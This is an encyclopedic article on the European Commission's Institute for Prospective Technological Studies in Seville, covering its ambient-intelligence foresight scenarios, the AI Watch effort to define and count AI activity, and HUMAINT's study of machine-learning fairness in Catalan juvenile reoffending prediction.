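# The JRC Institute for Prospective Technological Studies in Seville and the European Commission's AI research there

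## The institute in Seville and its foresight, 1994 to 2016

The Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS) was the European Commission's in-house institute for technology foresight and socio-economic analysis. It worked in Seville from 1994 until 2016, when its parent body, the Joint Research Centre, abolished its separate institutes. Researchers at the same site went on to study artificial intelligence, and the Commission drew on their work for the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets duties for AI according to risk. IPTS mostly brought experts together to think through possible futures, whereas the later teams counted AI activity, studied how AI affects people, and analysed technical questions for lawmakers.

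The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission department that does scientific research to support EU policy. It began as the Joint Nuclear Research Centre, provided for in the Euratom Treaty, which six countries signed in Rome on 25 March 1957. Laboratories followed at Ispra in Italy, Petten in the Netherlands, Geel in Belgium and Karlsruhe in Germany. The centre dropped "Nuclear" from its name in the 1970s, as it took up the environment, remote sensing and solar power, and it turned increasingly to policy support over the next two decades. By 2017 it had 2,850 staff at six sites and was the only Commission service to do its own research, according to its *60 stories for the 60th anniversary* (2017). Another department, DG CONNECT, called DG Information Society until 2012, is responsible for digital policy and was the institute's usual partner in work on computing.

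From 1978 to 1993 the Commission ran a programme called FAST (Forecasting and Assessment in the field of Science and Technology). IPTS gave it a permanent staff for such work. Antonio Ruberti, the Commissioner for research, called the institute a key part of the machinery for monitoring science and technology and weighing options for research policy, according to CORDIS's *The Joint Research Centre's Institute for Prospective Technological Studies established in Seville* (1994). The institute already existed on paper within the JRC when the Spanish government, which was taking a growing interest in technology forecasting, offered premises and equipment, according to CORDIS's *Commission selects Seville for the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies*. On 15 April 1994 Ruberti and Elias Fereres, Spain's Secretary of State for universities and research, signed the agreement that placed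 IPTS in Seville's Cartuja technology park. Most of the other seven JRC institutes worked on physical subjects such as advanced materials, reference materials or the transuranium elements.

### Expert judgement as evidence

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform present decisions, whereas forecasting tries to predict which future will happen. Because there is no data from the future, foresight relies on judgement. The organisers choose people who know different parts of a subject, set a horizon of perhaps ten years, and ask what might change and what each change would depend on. The panel may answer rounds of questionnaires, rank technologies, or write scenarios, which are short stories set in the future. From a scenario, the panel works backwards to the conditions needed for it to come true. The results therefore depend on who is on the panel, and readers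 can check the reasoning but have no margin of error to consult.

IPTS did part of this work through the European Science and Technology Observatory (ESTO), a network of research organisations across Europe that the institute's founders had planned in 1994. The network watched for new developments and wrote studies for the institute and, through it, for EU policymakers. After about ten years, two successors replaced it. One tracked national research policies, and the other supplied technical and economic studies. IPTS also published *The IPTS Report*, a magazine that appeared nearly every month in four languages and carried short articles on technologies that might soon require a political decision. It was meant for policymakers with little time and no technical training.

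The Futures Project, which began in 1998, used expert panels to look at Europe up to 2010. The panels wrote reports for EU policymakers on how new technology, an ageing population, the single currency and EU enlargement might together affect jobs and competitiveness. FISTERA, a foresight network on information technology that ran from 2002 to 2005, compared different countries' foresight exercises, mapped likely paths for individual technologies and surveyed experts online. Its main audience was the officials who planned EU research on computing.

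IPTS produced the PREDICT series with DG Information Society and later DG CONNECT. In the series, economists used statistics to measure how much European businesses and governments spent on research in information and communication technology, and compared the totals with those of the United States and other competitors. From 2004, the institute also hosted conferences in Seville on Future-Oriented Technology Analysis. The conference papers discussed methods for combining foresight, forecasting and technology assessment, and were meant for practitioners and the officials who fund their work.

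The Information Society unit did the IPTS work closest to AI. *Joint Research Centre (JRC)*, a partner profile from FIDIS, an EU research network on identity, describes the unit's job as adding analysis of demand and social impact to a research policy that tended to start from the technology. The unit's best-known product was a set of four stories about ordinary people in 2010.

### Ambient intelligence

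Ambient intelligence was the vision of everyday surroundings full of connected devices that sense who is present and respond. The term entered EU policy in 1999 through the Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG), a body of outside advisers to the Commission, which called on Europe to build an "ambient intelligence landscape". Jean-Claude Burgelman, who worked on the project at IPTS, later wrote that one reason for the interest was that European policymakers wanted a vision of their own that went beyond the emphasis on infrastructure coming mainly from the United States (Burgelman, in *Slow Food, Slow Growth….Slow Ict.The Environmental Intelligence Perspective*).

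In May 2000 ISTAG commissioned scenarios to make the idea of ambient intelligence concrete. IPTS and DG Information Society ran the exercise under a working group chaired by Martin Schuurmans of Philips. About 35 experts took part, from universities and from companies such as DaimlerChrysler and France Telecom, and the main group met twice. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) presented the results the following February. Its stated purpose was to focus discussion on what computing research the EU should fund in its next multi-year programme.

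The group arranged its stories along two axes, one running from efficiency to sociability and the other from the individual to the community. For each story it listed the social, commercial and technical conditions and drew a rough timeline. It then identified what the stories had in common.

Maria, the efficient individual, lands in a Far Eastern country with a single communicator on her wrist. It handles the identity checks as she walks through immigration. A hire car unlocks as she approaches, and her hotel room adjusts to her tastes. She gives a sales presentation, which is encrypted again a minute and a half after she finishes. She then gets an alert from her heart monitor to rest, and has a large gin and tonic. Dimitrios, the sociable individual, has a "Digital Me" that answers his calls.

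The other two stories need whole systems to change. Carmen asks for a lift to work and software matches her with a passing driver. Her fridge detects that she lacks milk and eggs for a cake, and her groceries are left in a locked delivery box. When pollution passes a threshold, the city lowers the top speed of every motor vehicle. Annette and Solomon belong to a study group, with members aged 10 to 75, that meets in a room whose software greets each of them, proposes work for the day and consults a human mentor. When Solomon first arrives, the system asks his permission before fetching his record from the last study room he used. Ducatel and colleagues thought Maria's world could come relatively early and Dimitrios's was also near. They thought Carmen's needed heavy public investment and new habits, and Annette and Solomon's was probably the most distant.

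From the four stories the group drew five technical requirements:

- hardware small and frugal enough to disappear into objects, which meant new sensors, displays and power sources;
- fixed and mobile networks that work as one;
- very large numbers of devices able to form temporary networks for a task;
- interfaces that feel natural, through speech, gesture and dialogue;
- dependability and security, including secure identification and encryption.

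AI came under the fourth of these. The group wanted software agents that could negotiate and hold a dialogue, and it thought the main difficulty was moving from systems that work in one narrow domain to systems that work across many. It expected the relevant techniques to spread gradually and did not count on one large breakthrough. For hardware, it estimated that common platforms for connecting devices would arrive around 2003 or 2004, and that a shift towards combined nano- and micro-scale components would come in 2008 or 2009.

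The social conditions were at least as demanding. The experts held that people would accept ambient intelligence only if it helped human contact, built skills, earned trust, and was compatible with a sustainable way of life. Ordinary people also had to be able to control it, and the group repeatedly brought up an off switch. The experts could find no convincing revenue model for the fast networks assumed in all four stories. Ducatel and colleagues called their timelines impressionistic, and the Carmen group did not manage to map Europe's strengths and weaknesses.

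The exercise reached its intended audience. Times Higher Education (2002) presented the scenarios as a glimpse of what might result from the 3.6 billion euros set aside for information society research, the largest allocation in the new EU programme. By 2004, IPTS slides described ambient intelligence as "an accepted paradigm" for that research, citing counts of Google links and Amazon titles. The institute was not a neutral judge of its own success. Influence is also a poor test of the scenarios' accuracy, because a vision that guides research funding can bring about some of what it describes.

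### Dark scenarios

All four stories of 2001 take place in worlds where ambient intelligence has largely worked. Ducatel and colleagues said the scenarios were complementary and did not describe distinct alternative futures. Problems appear in the margins and annexes, but none is central to a plot.

A later project, Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence (SWAMI), deliberately wrote scenarios in which things went wrong. It began in February 2005 and ran for 18 months with EU funding. *The dark side of ambient intelligence* lists its partners as IPTS, the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany, the Finnish research centre VTT, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the British consultancy Trilateral Research. The team first searched existing scenarios for threats to privacy, identity and security, and Friedewald, Vildjiounaite and colleagues published this work. The team then wrote four scenarios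 of its own. *Dark scenarios* (Ahonen and colleagues, 2008) defines a dark scenario as a vision of a future "that we do not want to become reality", written to show policymakers where new rules might be necessary.

The team analysed each script using the same steps. They set out the situation, the technologies and their uses, what drove the characters, and the issues that followed. Finally, they did a reality check, assessing how likely the story was and whether its technology was plausible.

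One of the scripts concerns a company that buys and sells profiles of individuals. It has iris scanners on its doors and makes every employee carry a location implant. Three members of staff, each with authorised access to part of the data, pool their access, copy the files and fly to Costa Rica, where the tracking networks do not reach. The directors keep quiet about the theft until a newspaper exposes it. The analysis shows that the company had guarded against outsiders but had little protection against insiders who worked together, a weakness that a list of security products would not reveal. It also identifies the less obvious danger that people may come under suspicion because data about them is missing. Immigration officials in the story threaten to turn away travellers from countries without ambient networks, because too little data exists to profile them.

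The project's proposals appear in *Safeguards* (2010), a chapter of the book that David Wright and colleagues edited from its results. They build on four ideas from privacy engineering. Anonymity means using a service without revealing one's identity. Pseudonymity also hides the user's identity but keeps the user accountable. Unlinkability means nobody can tell that the same person used two services, and unobservability means nobody can tell that a service is in use. Ambient intelligence makes all four harder to achieve. People can pay cash or switch off a phone, but they can hardly avoid sensors they cannot see. Cameras and body sensors can also record what walls and the human body used to keep private.

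Many of the technical proposals are specific. Devices should record selected features of a signal and discard the raw data. Shops should wipe the details from a garment's radio tag at the till. A location service should broadcast its information to everyone nearby, so that no phone has to reveal its presence by sending a request. Users should be able to reverse anything the system has learned about them, and to disconnect without seeming to hide something. The strictest proposal was to confine video cameras and body sensors to safety uses until software could recognise sensitive material and avoid recording it. No such software existed, and it was also supposed to adapt to common sense and to the etiquette of different cultures, which the chapter describes as hard to achieve soon.

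Other safeguards relied on institutions: standards, audits, open-source security software and legal liability for vendors. The chapter expresses doubts about some of them. For instance, consumers still barely knew about privacy seals on websites after some eight years. Wright, Gutwirth and Friedewald (2007), in *Shining light on the dark side of ambient intelligence*, found gaps in the existing law and addressed recommendations to governments, industry, civil society, universities and individuals. The project also called for a privacy impact assessment for every publicly funded project. Since 2018 EU data protection law has required a similar assessment wherever data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, though many others besides SWAMI had supported the idea.

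### The Digital Me, 2001 to 2026

Enough time has passed to check one of the stories in detail. Dimitrios, who is 32 and works for a food company, is having coffee with colleagues at four in the afternoon. His Digital Me, or D-Me, is a device in his clothes that has been learning about him for two years. It answers calls in several languages, in a copy of his voice and accent. When his wife rings, it first tries to postpone the call, then decides the matter is urgent and alerts him. Their son needs to learn about daily life in Egypt for his homework, so the D-Me finds an Egyptian girl of the same age, and the two children talk by video with live translation. The D-Me has also picked up a request from the device of an elderly man who has left home without his heart medicine. Dimitrios takes the same drug. The D-Me passes on the addresses of nearby pharmacies without giving Dimitrios's name.

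In 2010 nothing like this was on sale. In February that year the start-up Siri released an iPhone app that could book a restaurant table or a taxi on a spoken request, and in August Google let people dictate messages and place calls by voice on Android phones. Both carried out single commands, each of which the owner had to give. Skype began a public trial of live translation for video calls in December 2014, and schoolchildren in Mexico and the United States were among the first to try it. Google's Call Screen, which answers the phone and asks callers what they want, followed in 2018. In January 2025 OpenAI gave paying subscribers in the United States a general-purpose agent called Operator, which could use a web browser for them. By late 2026 the personal agents on sale could browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their owners connected.

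The panel did well at predicting what the technology would do. A personal agent that knows its owner, handles messages and runs errands is now a consumer product, and software can copy an individual voice. The panel did worse at predicting how the technology would work. It imagined wearable devices exchanging personal data with one another at short range, and people mostly no longer carrying phones because they could borrow a screen in any café. Today's agents run largely in data centres, and people reach them through their phones. The panel also expected techniques to spread gradually, but today's agents depend on large language models, which took the field a long way in a few years.

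The date was wrong by well over a decade, and the experts had the means to know it. The technical annex on Dimitrios states that the speech and speaker recognition the D-Me relies on was not expected by 2010, because of background noise, differences between voices and weak models of spoken language. It also rates the device's decision-making as very difficult. Yet the main text of the same document places Dimitrios among the nearer-term scenarios. The year was part of the assignment, so the scenario was set then whether or not the technology would be ready.

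The annex lists privacy, hacking, false identities, criminal use and unequal access as risks. Most of these apply to any networked device, so the list deserves only modest credit. The details of the story reveal more. Dimitrios meant to update his profile regularly but never did, and he now trusts the device to manage without him. A server crash at his provider has wiped part of his data. His wife hates the device and suspects him of leading parallel lives. A list of technical requirements would leave out over-reliance, dependence on a provider and the resentment of the person at the other end of a call. The annex also omits a danger peculiar to present-day agents, which can obey instructions hidden in a web page or an email. The exchange about heart medicine, which the script presents as a success for privacy, looks less safe in the light of SWAMI's work. The D-Me withholds a name, but it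 uses Dimitrios's medical data to answer a stranger's device nearby, which creates the kind of link between a person and a record that unlinkability is supposed to prevent.

In general, writing out an ordinary afternoon makes a panel notice what the afternoon depends on, and a script about failure can reveal a risk that nobody had listed. Neither shows how likely the events are. The experts chose their four stories for contrast and did not estimate their probabilities, and a fifth story might have been more likely than any of them. Ducatel and colleagues wrote that the scenarios "are not predictions". Officials had good reason to conclude from them that secure identification or an off switch was needed, but not to rely on the 2010 date in their plans.

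### The 2016 reorganisation

The JRC reorganised in 2016 and adopted a new strategy to 2030. Thematic directorates, several of them spread over more than one site, replaced the institutes, and IPTS ceased to exist as a body with its own name and director. Most of its work went to the Directorate for Growth and Innovation, which was based in Seville and included the digital economy unit. The economists who modelled energy, transport and climate joined the Directorate for Energy, Transport and Climate, and the agricultural economists joined Sustainable Resources. Both groups stayed in Seville, although their new directorates were based mainly elsewhere.

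The offices in the Cartuja park therefore kept most of their researchers. The JRC later studied AI and algorithms through three bodies that all had staff there: AI Watch, HUMAINT and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. The Commission had founded the institute to do foresight, but that work was now based in Brussels, in a unit that also did behavioural research and policy design and ran the Commission's EU Policy Lab.

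## How AI Watch defined and counted AI

In 2018 the JRC began to measure existing AI. Craglia, Annoni and colleagues (2018) wrote *Artificial Intelligence* to offer an independent European view, because most of the hundreds of reports on AI published each year came from industrial or national interests. They covered ethics, law, education, jobs, cybersecurity, energy use and data. They defined AI loosely, as any machine or algorithm that can observe its environment, learn, and then act intelligently or propose decisions. They also published a first count of the organisations working on AI around the world.

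In December of that year the Commission and the member states published the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, which encouraged every country to adopt a national strategy and set a common investment target. The Commission monitored its own plan through AI Watch, which the JRC ran with DG CONNECT, the department responsible for the policy. DG CONNECT officials had first suggested an observatory, according to *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020). Representatives of the member states, 28 at the time, sat on AI Watch's steering group.

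### A definition made for counting

The economists behind PREDICT could use official statistics, because statisticians already had categories for the computing and telecommunications industries. AI has no such category, and a carmaker, a hospital and a software firm may all work on it. AI Watch therefore needed an operational definition, a set of rules for deciding which activities to count.

For *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues first read 55 documents from 1955 to 2019, made up of 29 policy and institutional reports, 23 research publications and 3 market reports. Many defined AI by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself hard to define or measure, so the definitions tended to describe an ideal and were little help in counting AI. Four features came up repeatedly: perceiving the environment, processing information, making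 decisions (including reasoning and learning), and achieving specific goals.

The team started with the definition from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people whom the Commission had appointed from universities, industry and civil society. The group defined AI systems as software, possibly with hardware, that humans design to pursue a complex goal. Such a system gathers data about its surroundings, interprets the data, reasons about it and chooses the best action. The definition covers programs that follow symbolic rules and those that learn a numerical model. Samoili and colleagues chose it because it included all four features, but conceded that it was too technical for purposes such as business surveys.

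The team could not search a database with a definition like that, so it divided AI into domains. Five are "core" domains: reasoning, planning, learning, communication (the processing of human language) and perception (computer vision and audio). Three "transversal" domains cut across them: integration and interaction, which includes robots and self-driving vehicles; AI services, such as tools that firms rent through the cloud; and ethics and philosophy. The domains overlap, since most computer vision now relies on machine learning.

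The team then drew up keywords for each domain:

1. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords. Using three separate years helped them catch both new terms and fading ones.
2. They identified 137 specialist journals that had published these articles and collected all the AI-related papers in them from the same years. This gave 25,600 papers with 57,850 different keywords. They took the 300 most frequent keywords for each year and removed generic terms.
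3. Companies do not attach keywords to their descriptions, so the team extracted the most common phrases of one to three words and picked out the relevant ones by hand.
4. Researchers at the JRC merged synonyms and shortened the list.
5. They ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words which tend to occur together, on about 64,000 documents from research and industry. It produced six groups, and the team added the leading terms from each.
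6. Outside experts reviewed the list and suggested additions.

The last step changed the result considerably. The team added terms for knowledge representation, reasoning and AI ethics only after the experts pointed out that the earlier steps had captured some areas poorly. A list based only on frequent words would have favoured topics that were already popular.

The Joint Research Centre published a second edition, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, in October 2021. It kept the combination of taxonomy and keywords, extended the literature review to 2021 and added the legal definition from the newly proposed AI Act. It also described other ways to divide the field, such as by type of algorithm, by the mental ability a system reproduces, or by the function it performs.

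### How a firm enters the count

AI Watch searched for the keywords in descriptions of companies' main business, papers at leading AI and robotics conferences, and patent applications. It counted a firm, research institute or public body as a "player" if it had relevant activity in any of these sources.

Some keywords count on their own, and Samoili and colleagues gave "deep learning", "face recognition" and "swarm intelligence" as examples. Others, such as "clustering", "accountability" and "industrial robot", are also used outside AI, so they count only when they appear alongside a core AI term.

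AI Watch would include a hypothetical Bilbao firm whose entry in a business database reads "we use deep learning to find faulty welds", because the phrase "deep learning" is enough to qualify. The firm would count as one Spanish player, and the rest of the text would help place it in a thematic area. AI Watch would exclude the firm if its entry read only "we use clustering to group customers".

A purely automatic search can produce false positives. For example, it would count a consultancy that trains teachers and promises "deep learning for every pupil", because the term "deep learning" is enough on its own to qualify a description. Educators use the phrase to mean understanding a subject rather than memorising it, and the consultancy has nothing to do with AI.

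The keyword list could also miss companies that worked on AI. The list published in 2020 has entries for "chatbot", "machine translation" and "generative adversarial network", but none for "language model" or "transformer", the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. If a start-up in 2021 had described its business only as "building large language models for lawyers", AI Watch would not have counted it until it filed a patent or published a paper that used a listed term. The team planned to update the list for this reason, but any such list lags behind the newest work, which is often what policymakers most want to know about.

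### The worldwide landscape

AI Watch counted about 34,000 players worldwide for 2009 to 2018. The Joint Research Centre's *EU in the global Artificial Intelligence landscape* (2021) extended the period to 2020 and updated the count to about 44,600. The United States had 31% of these players, China 26% and the EU 13%. Firms made up 94% of the total. The EU had 0.34 players per billion euros of GDP, ranking eighth among the ten leading places, while Israel had about 2.5.

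The EU looked stronger in particular fields. The researchers measured specialisation by dividing a field's share of a region's AI activity by its share of world AI activity. Autonomous robotics accounted for 7.4% of AI activity in the EU and 2.1% worldwide, a ratio of about 3.5, though the EU's share was only 1.6 times that of the United States. The worldwide share was low largely because China had a great deal of activity in other fields and little in robotics.

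The ranking of regions also depends on whether one counts organisations or their activities. The United States has the most organisations, but China has almost three times as many recorded activities as the United States, most of them patent applications. Chinese organisations averaged 6.4 activities each, American ones 1.8 and EU ones 1.4. Multiplying these averages by the number of organisations gives roughly 73,000 activities for China, 25,000 for the United States and 8,000 for the EU.

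Righi, Pineda León and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch Index 2021*, put these counts into a wider set of 22 indicators with five dimensions:

- the global landscape, including specialisation and investment;
- industry, including the types of AI firm and new robotics companies;
- research and development, including patents, papers and networks of collaborators;
- technology, meaning performance on standard tests and work on technical standards;
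- society, meaning the diversity of AI researchers and the teaching of AI at universities.

The EU came second to the United States in papers at leading conferences, and its researchers were well connected. It did much worse at combining research with business, with only 43 firms that both had AI as their main business and filed AI patents, compared with 233 in the United States and 226 in China. AI was more common in master's degrees than in bachelor's degrees, which the team took as a sign that universities treat it as a specialised subject for later study. They recommended teaching it more widely at all levels.

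Investment was harder to measure because companies rarely report AI spending separately. AI Watch's economists treated AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing, and estimated how much was spent on developing and adopting it. By their figures, combined public and private investment rose in every member state between 2018 and 2019, and private investment accounted for most of the increase. The EU met its target of more than 20 billion euros for 2018 to 2020, according to Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments*, but the gap with the United States kept growing.

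### Strategies and public services

Two other strands of AI Watch's work relied on reading documents and collecting cases. AI Watch and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies, reviewed national AI strategies and published the results in several editions. By 2024 the Commission had counted 23 such strategies in the EU. Such a review shows what governments have promised and where the gaps between countries are, but a published strategy is weak evidence that anything has changed.

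The other strand listed uses of AI in public services. In *AI Watch*, Nativi reported 230 cases in 2020 from the EU, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The 2022 inventory listed 686. The researchers had had longer to search and had more contacts to ask, so the increase does not necessarily mean that use of AI tripled in two years. The inventories are best read as collections of examples, which can show officials what similar offices elsewhere have tried.

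### Readiness and generality

Counting organisations shows little about whether their technology works. Many supposed breakthroughs in AI amount to a highly cited paper or a good score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. The JRC's researchers wanted to know how far such results were from usable products.

AI Watch borrowed the technology readiness scale that NASA devised for space equipment and that the EU also uses in research funding. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. Level 3 requires an experimental proof of concept, and level 4 requires a laboratory test. At level 7, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in the setting where people will use it. At level 9, the complete system has been shown to work in actual operation.

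AI fits this scale awkwardly. A spacecraft valve performs one function, whereas "machine translation" could mean translating weather bulletins between two languages or translating any text between any pair. Bulletin translation can be at level 9 while general translation is still in the laboratory. *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) therefore plotted readiness against generality, the breadth of what a technology can do. Each technology became a curve on a chart, and in most cases readiness fell as generality rose. Comparing charts from different times shows whether a field is improving at its existing narrow task or moving into broader ones. The report used such changes to forecast short-term and medium-term trends, and *AI Watch* (Martinez Plumed, Caballero Benítez and colleagues, 2022) repeated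 the exercise.

The 2020 assessment rated high readiness as achievable for narrow technologies but still out of reach for more general capabilities. That rating is now out of date. In June 2026 the Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* described many civil servants using generative AI every day to draft emails, summarise reports and flag compliance problems. A single general-purpose system can do all of these different tasks in ordinary working conditions, which is what the top of the scale requires. The same study, based on 31 interviews, found most administrations still working out how to use the technology safely and at scale. A readiness level indicates that people have put a system to work, but is less informative about how often the system makes mistakes. Being in use is a weaker sign of reliability for general-purpose AI than it usually is for engineering hardware.

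José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Valencia, had also advised on the 2020 definition. He worked on related questions with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's survival. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues proposed a way to measure generality separately from capability, for animals and people as well as machines. For example, two systems might each solve 50 of 100 tasks, but one solves the 50 easiest, whatever the subject, while the other solves some very hard tasks and fails some very easy ones. The first is more general, because a task's difficulty is enough to predict whether the system will solve it. A benchmark that reports only the average score would not show this difference.

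In another paper with Cambridge, researchers studied about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks and found that groups were more likely to set a new record if they drew on several institutions and kept working on a problem. The JRC's HUMAINT team also used benchmarks to study which occupations AI might affect.

### What the counts measure

A keyword count measures how many organisations use the researchers' chosen terms in their publications, patents or descriptions of their work. This is a useful start for a new technology that official statistics do not cover, and anyone can check the list of terms and dispute it. But each organisation counts as one player, whether it is Google or a company of three people, so the count is a poor measure of revenue, computing power or the quality of the models.

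The count depends as much on which records are included as on the words used to define AI. The global count left out EU-funded projects to keep the comparison fair, since few organisations outside Europe can join them. Adding them brings in 5,402 more EU players and nearly doubles the total. Only 8% of the organisations in those projects appeared elsewhere in the AI data. This could mean that EU funding draws newcomers into AI, or that it goes to many organisations whose interest ends with the grant. The Joint Research Centre acknowledged that its analysis could not show whether the funding led to later activity.

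Patents cause a similar problem. Righi and colleagues warned that lower standards and government subsidies had inflated the number of Chinese filings, so China's position might be weaker than it looked. They still considered China a leading power in AI because of its hardware industry and its access to data. By contrast, Craglia and colleagues had used only research material published in English, which probably led them to undercount China.

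The experts who validated the 2020 definition reviewed the taxonomy and the terms. Their review does not give a rate of false positives, which would require taking a random sample of the organisations found and checking how many really work on AI. The number of missed organisations is even harder to estimate, because they are not in the data. Small differences between countries therefore deserve little weight, but bad keywords alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between the EU and the United States.

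### The audit and the end of AI Watch

In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reported that the Commission had not monitored AI investment systematically and had coordinated its measures poorly with those of the member states. The auditors also found that the Commission lacked an "accurate overview" of the AI projects it funded, according to *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The investment targets had not changed since 2018.

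In its reply, the European Commission (2024) pointed out that AI Watch had monitored the Coordinated Plan from the start, in particular the adoption of national strategies. This is true but only partly answers the criticism, because the auditors also wanted the Commission to track its own projects and their results. AI Watch had estimated total investment across the economy. An auditor cannot judge whether a particular grant achieved anything from the number of firms that mention neural networks or a list of governments that have a strategy.

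AI Watch operated from 2018 to 2022, and the data in its online dashboards stop at 2020, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch* page. A flawed count can still reveal a trend if researchers repeat it in the same way every year, because many of the errors stay constant. But this series ended before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and before the AI Act came into force in August 2024, so the dashboards cannot show whether the Act has attracted AI firms to Europe or driven them away.

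The nearest thing to an update is the JRC's *Generative AI Outlook Report* (2025), which counts organisations working on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It gives the EU 7% of the world total, China 60% and the United States 12% (11% in the accompanying chart). The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?* repeats the main figures but describes them as shares of activities. Shares of organisations and shares of activities are not interchangeable, as the earlier figures for China and the United States showed.

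| Count | Subject and period | Players | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craglia and colleagues | AI, 2009–2018 | about 35,000 | 28% | 23% | 25%, with the UK |
| Joint Research Centre | AI, 2009–2020 | 44,600 | 31% | 26% | 13%, without the UK |
| *Generative AI Outlook Report* | Generative AI, 2009–2024 | over 72,000 | 12% | 60% | 7% |

The drops in the last column partly reflect changes in what was counted. Much of the first drop comes from Brexit, since adding the UK's 7% to the EU's 13% in the second count gives 20%. The third count uses a different dataset and covers only generative AI, yet it has far more players than the count of AI as a whole four years earlier, so the increase mixes growth with changes in method.

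Patents probably explain most of China's 60%. The JRC recorded more than 149,000 activities in generative AI and more than 120,000 patent filings. If the two totals cover the same filings, about four in five activities are patents. China accounts for 80% of patents and the EU for 2%. The EU does much better in research, where it ranks second in the world for publications. The United States is a distant second by number of players, but the JRC cautioned that it remained the centre of commercial development, with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

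The Scientific AI Hub has since replaced AI Watch as the main outlet for the JRC's work on AI. According to the Joint Research Centre's *About AI Watch* page, the hub brings together studies and tools from several teams on AI in science, healthcare and public administration, and supports the EU's 2025 strategy for AI in science. This support includes continually evaluating AI models for scientific research. In 2023, the Commission began work with the OECD on a separate framework for monitoring national strategies, investment and the uptake of AI.

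## Studies of AI's effects in justice, childhood, work and education

The HUMAINT team in Seville, whose name is short for human behaviour and machine intelligence, studies how AI affects people. It began as a three-year project of the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, where outside researchers work alongside the JRC's own. Its leader is Emilia Gómez of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, whose earlier research used computers to analyse music and singing. The university announced her appointment in November 2017 in *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*, and work started in 2018. The project continued beyond its three years, and the Joint Research Centre's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)* now describes a well-established team that also works on facial processing and automated driving. According to *HUMAINT* (Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues, 2021),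 team members publish their data and code, so outsiders can check the results.

### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

Courts and probation services in many countries use structured questionnaires to judge how likely an offender is to reoffend. The juvenile justice system in Catalonia uses SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. A professional rates the young person as low, moderate or high on 24 risk factors, such as past violence, school achievement and delinquency among friends, and notes which of six protective factors are present. The manual gives benchmarks for the ratings. For example, no earlier violent acts count as low, one or two as moderate, and three or more as high. The professional then judges the overall risk without using a formula.

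In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (2019), Tolan, Miron and colleagues asked whether machine learning could predict reoffending better and more cheaply than the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY). They started with all 4,753 people who finished a sentence in the Catalan juvenile system in 2010 for offences committed between the ages of 12 and 17. The comparison covers only the 855 who had a SAVRY assessment, of whom 321 had reoffended by the end of 2015.

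The team trained seven kinds of model and tested them on people left out of the training data, repeating this with 50 random seeds. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum of the 24 SAVRY ratings | 0.64 |
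| Professional's overall judgement | 0.66 |
| Best model using SAVRY information only | 0.66 |
| Best model using demographics and criminal history only | 0.70 |
| Best model using both | 0.71 |

The improvement over the professionals was modest, at about five more pairs ranked correctly in every hundred. Nearly all of it came from facts already in the file, such as age, sex, nationality and previous offences. A justice department could therefore have matched SAVRY's accuracy without paying for the assessments.

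However, the models' mistakes were uneven across groups. Among people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly labelled foreigners high-risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. They made this error less often for women than for men. SAVRY produced smaller gaps, and Tolan and colleagues judged it fair in general, except that young people of Maghrebi (North African) origin had a raised false-positive rate on the summed ratings and an even higher one under the professionals' judgement. The team treated any ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, a range that comes from American law and has no legal force in Catalonia.

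Much of the unevenness comes from differences in base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. In this sample the rate was 46% for foreigners and 32% for Spaniards, and 40% for men and 20% for women. Suppose a tool assesses 100 foreigners and 100 Spaniards who reoffend at those rates, and its labels mean the same thing for both groups. In each group, 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend, and 20% of people labelled low-risk do.

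| | Foreigners | Spaniards |
|---|---|---|
| Do not reoffend | 54 | 68 |
| Receive a high-risk label | 65 | 30 |
| Receive that label but do not reoffend | 26 | 12 |
| False-positive rate | 26 of 54, or 48% | 12 of 68, or 18% |

The tool has to label a larger share of foreigners than Spaniards as high risk. Four in ten high-risk labels are wrong, so foreigners who would not reoffend are more likely to be wrongly labelled than Spaniards who would not. A higher threshold for foreigners could equalise these error rates, but a high-risk label would then mean a greater chance of reoffending for a foreigner than for a Spaniard. Computer scientists have proved that when reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot have equal error rates and also give the label the same meaning for both, so somebody has to make a non-technical choice between the two standards.

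SAVRY's gaps were small because its ratings hardly vary with nationality. Foreigners averaged 16.3 points out of 48 and Spaniards 15.3. Some of the models used nationality directly, and in one of them, being Maghrebi raised the predicted probability of reoffending by about 15 percentage points, other things being equal. Removing nationality from the data does not solve the problem, since models that used only SAVRY information, which excludes nationality, still produced larger gaps than the summed ratings. The team later tried several methods of reducing the disparity, but none guaranteed a fair outcome.

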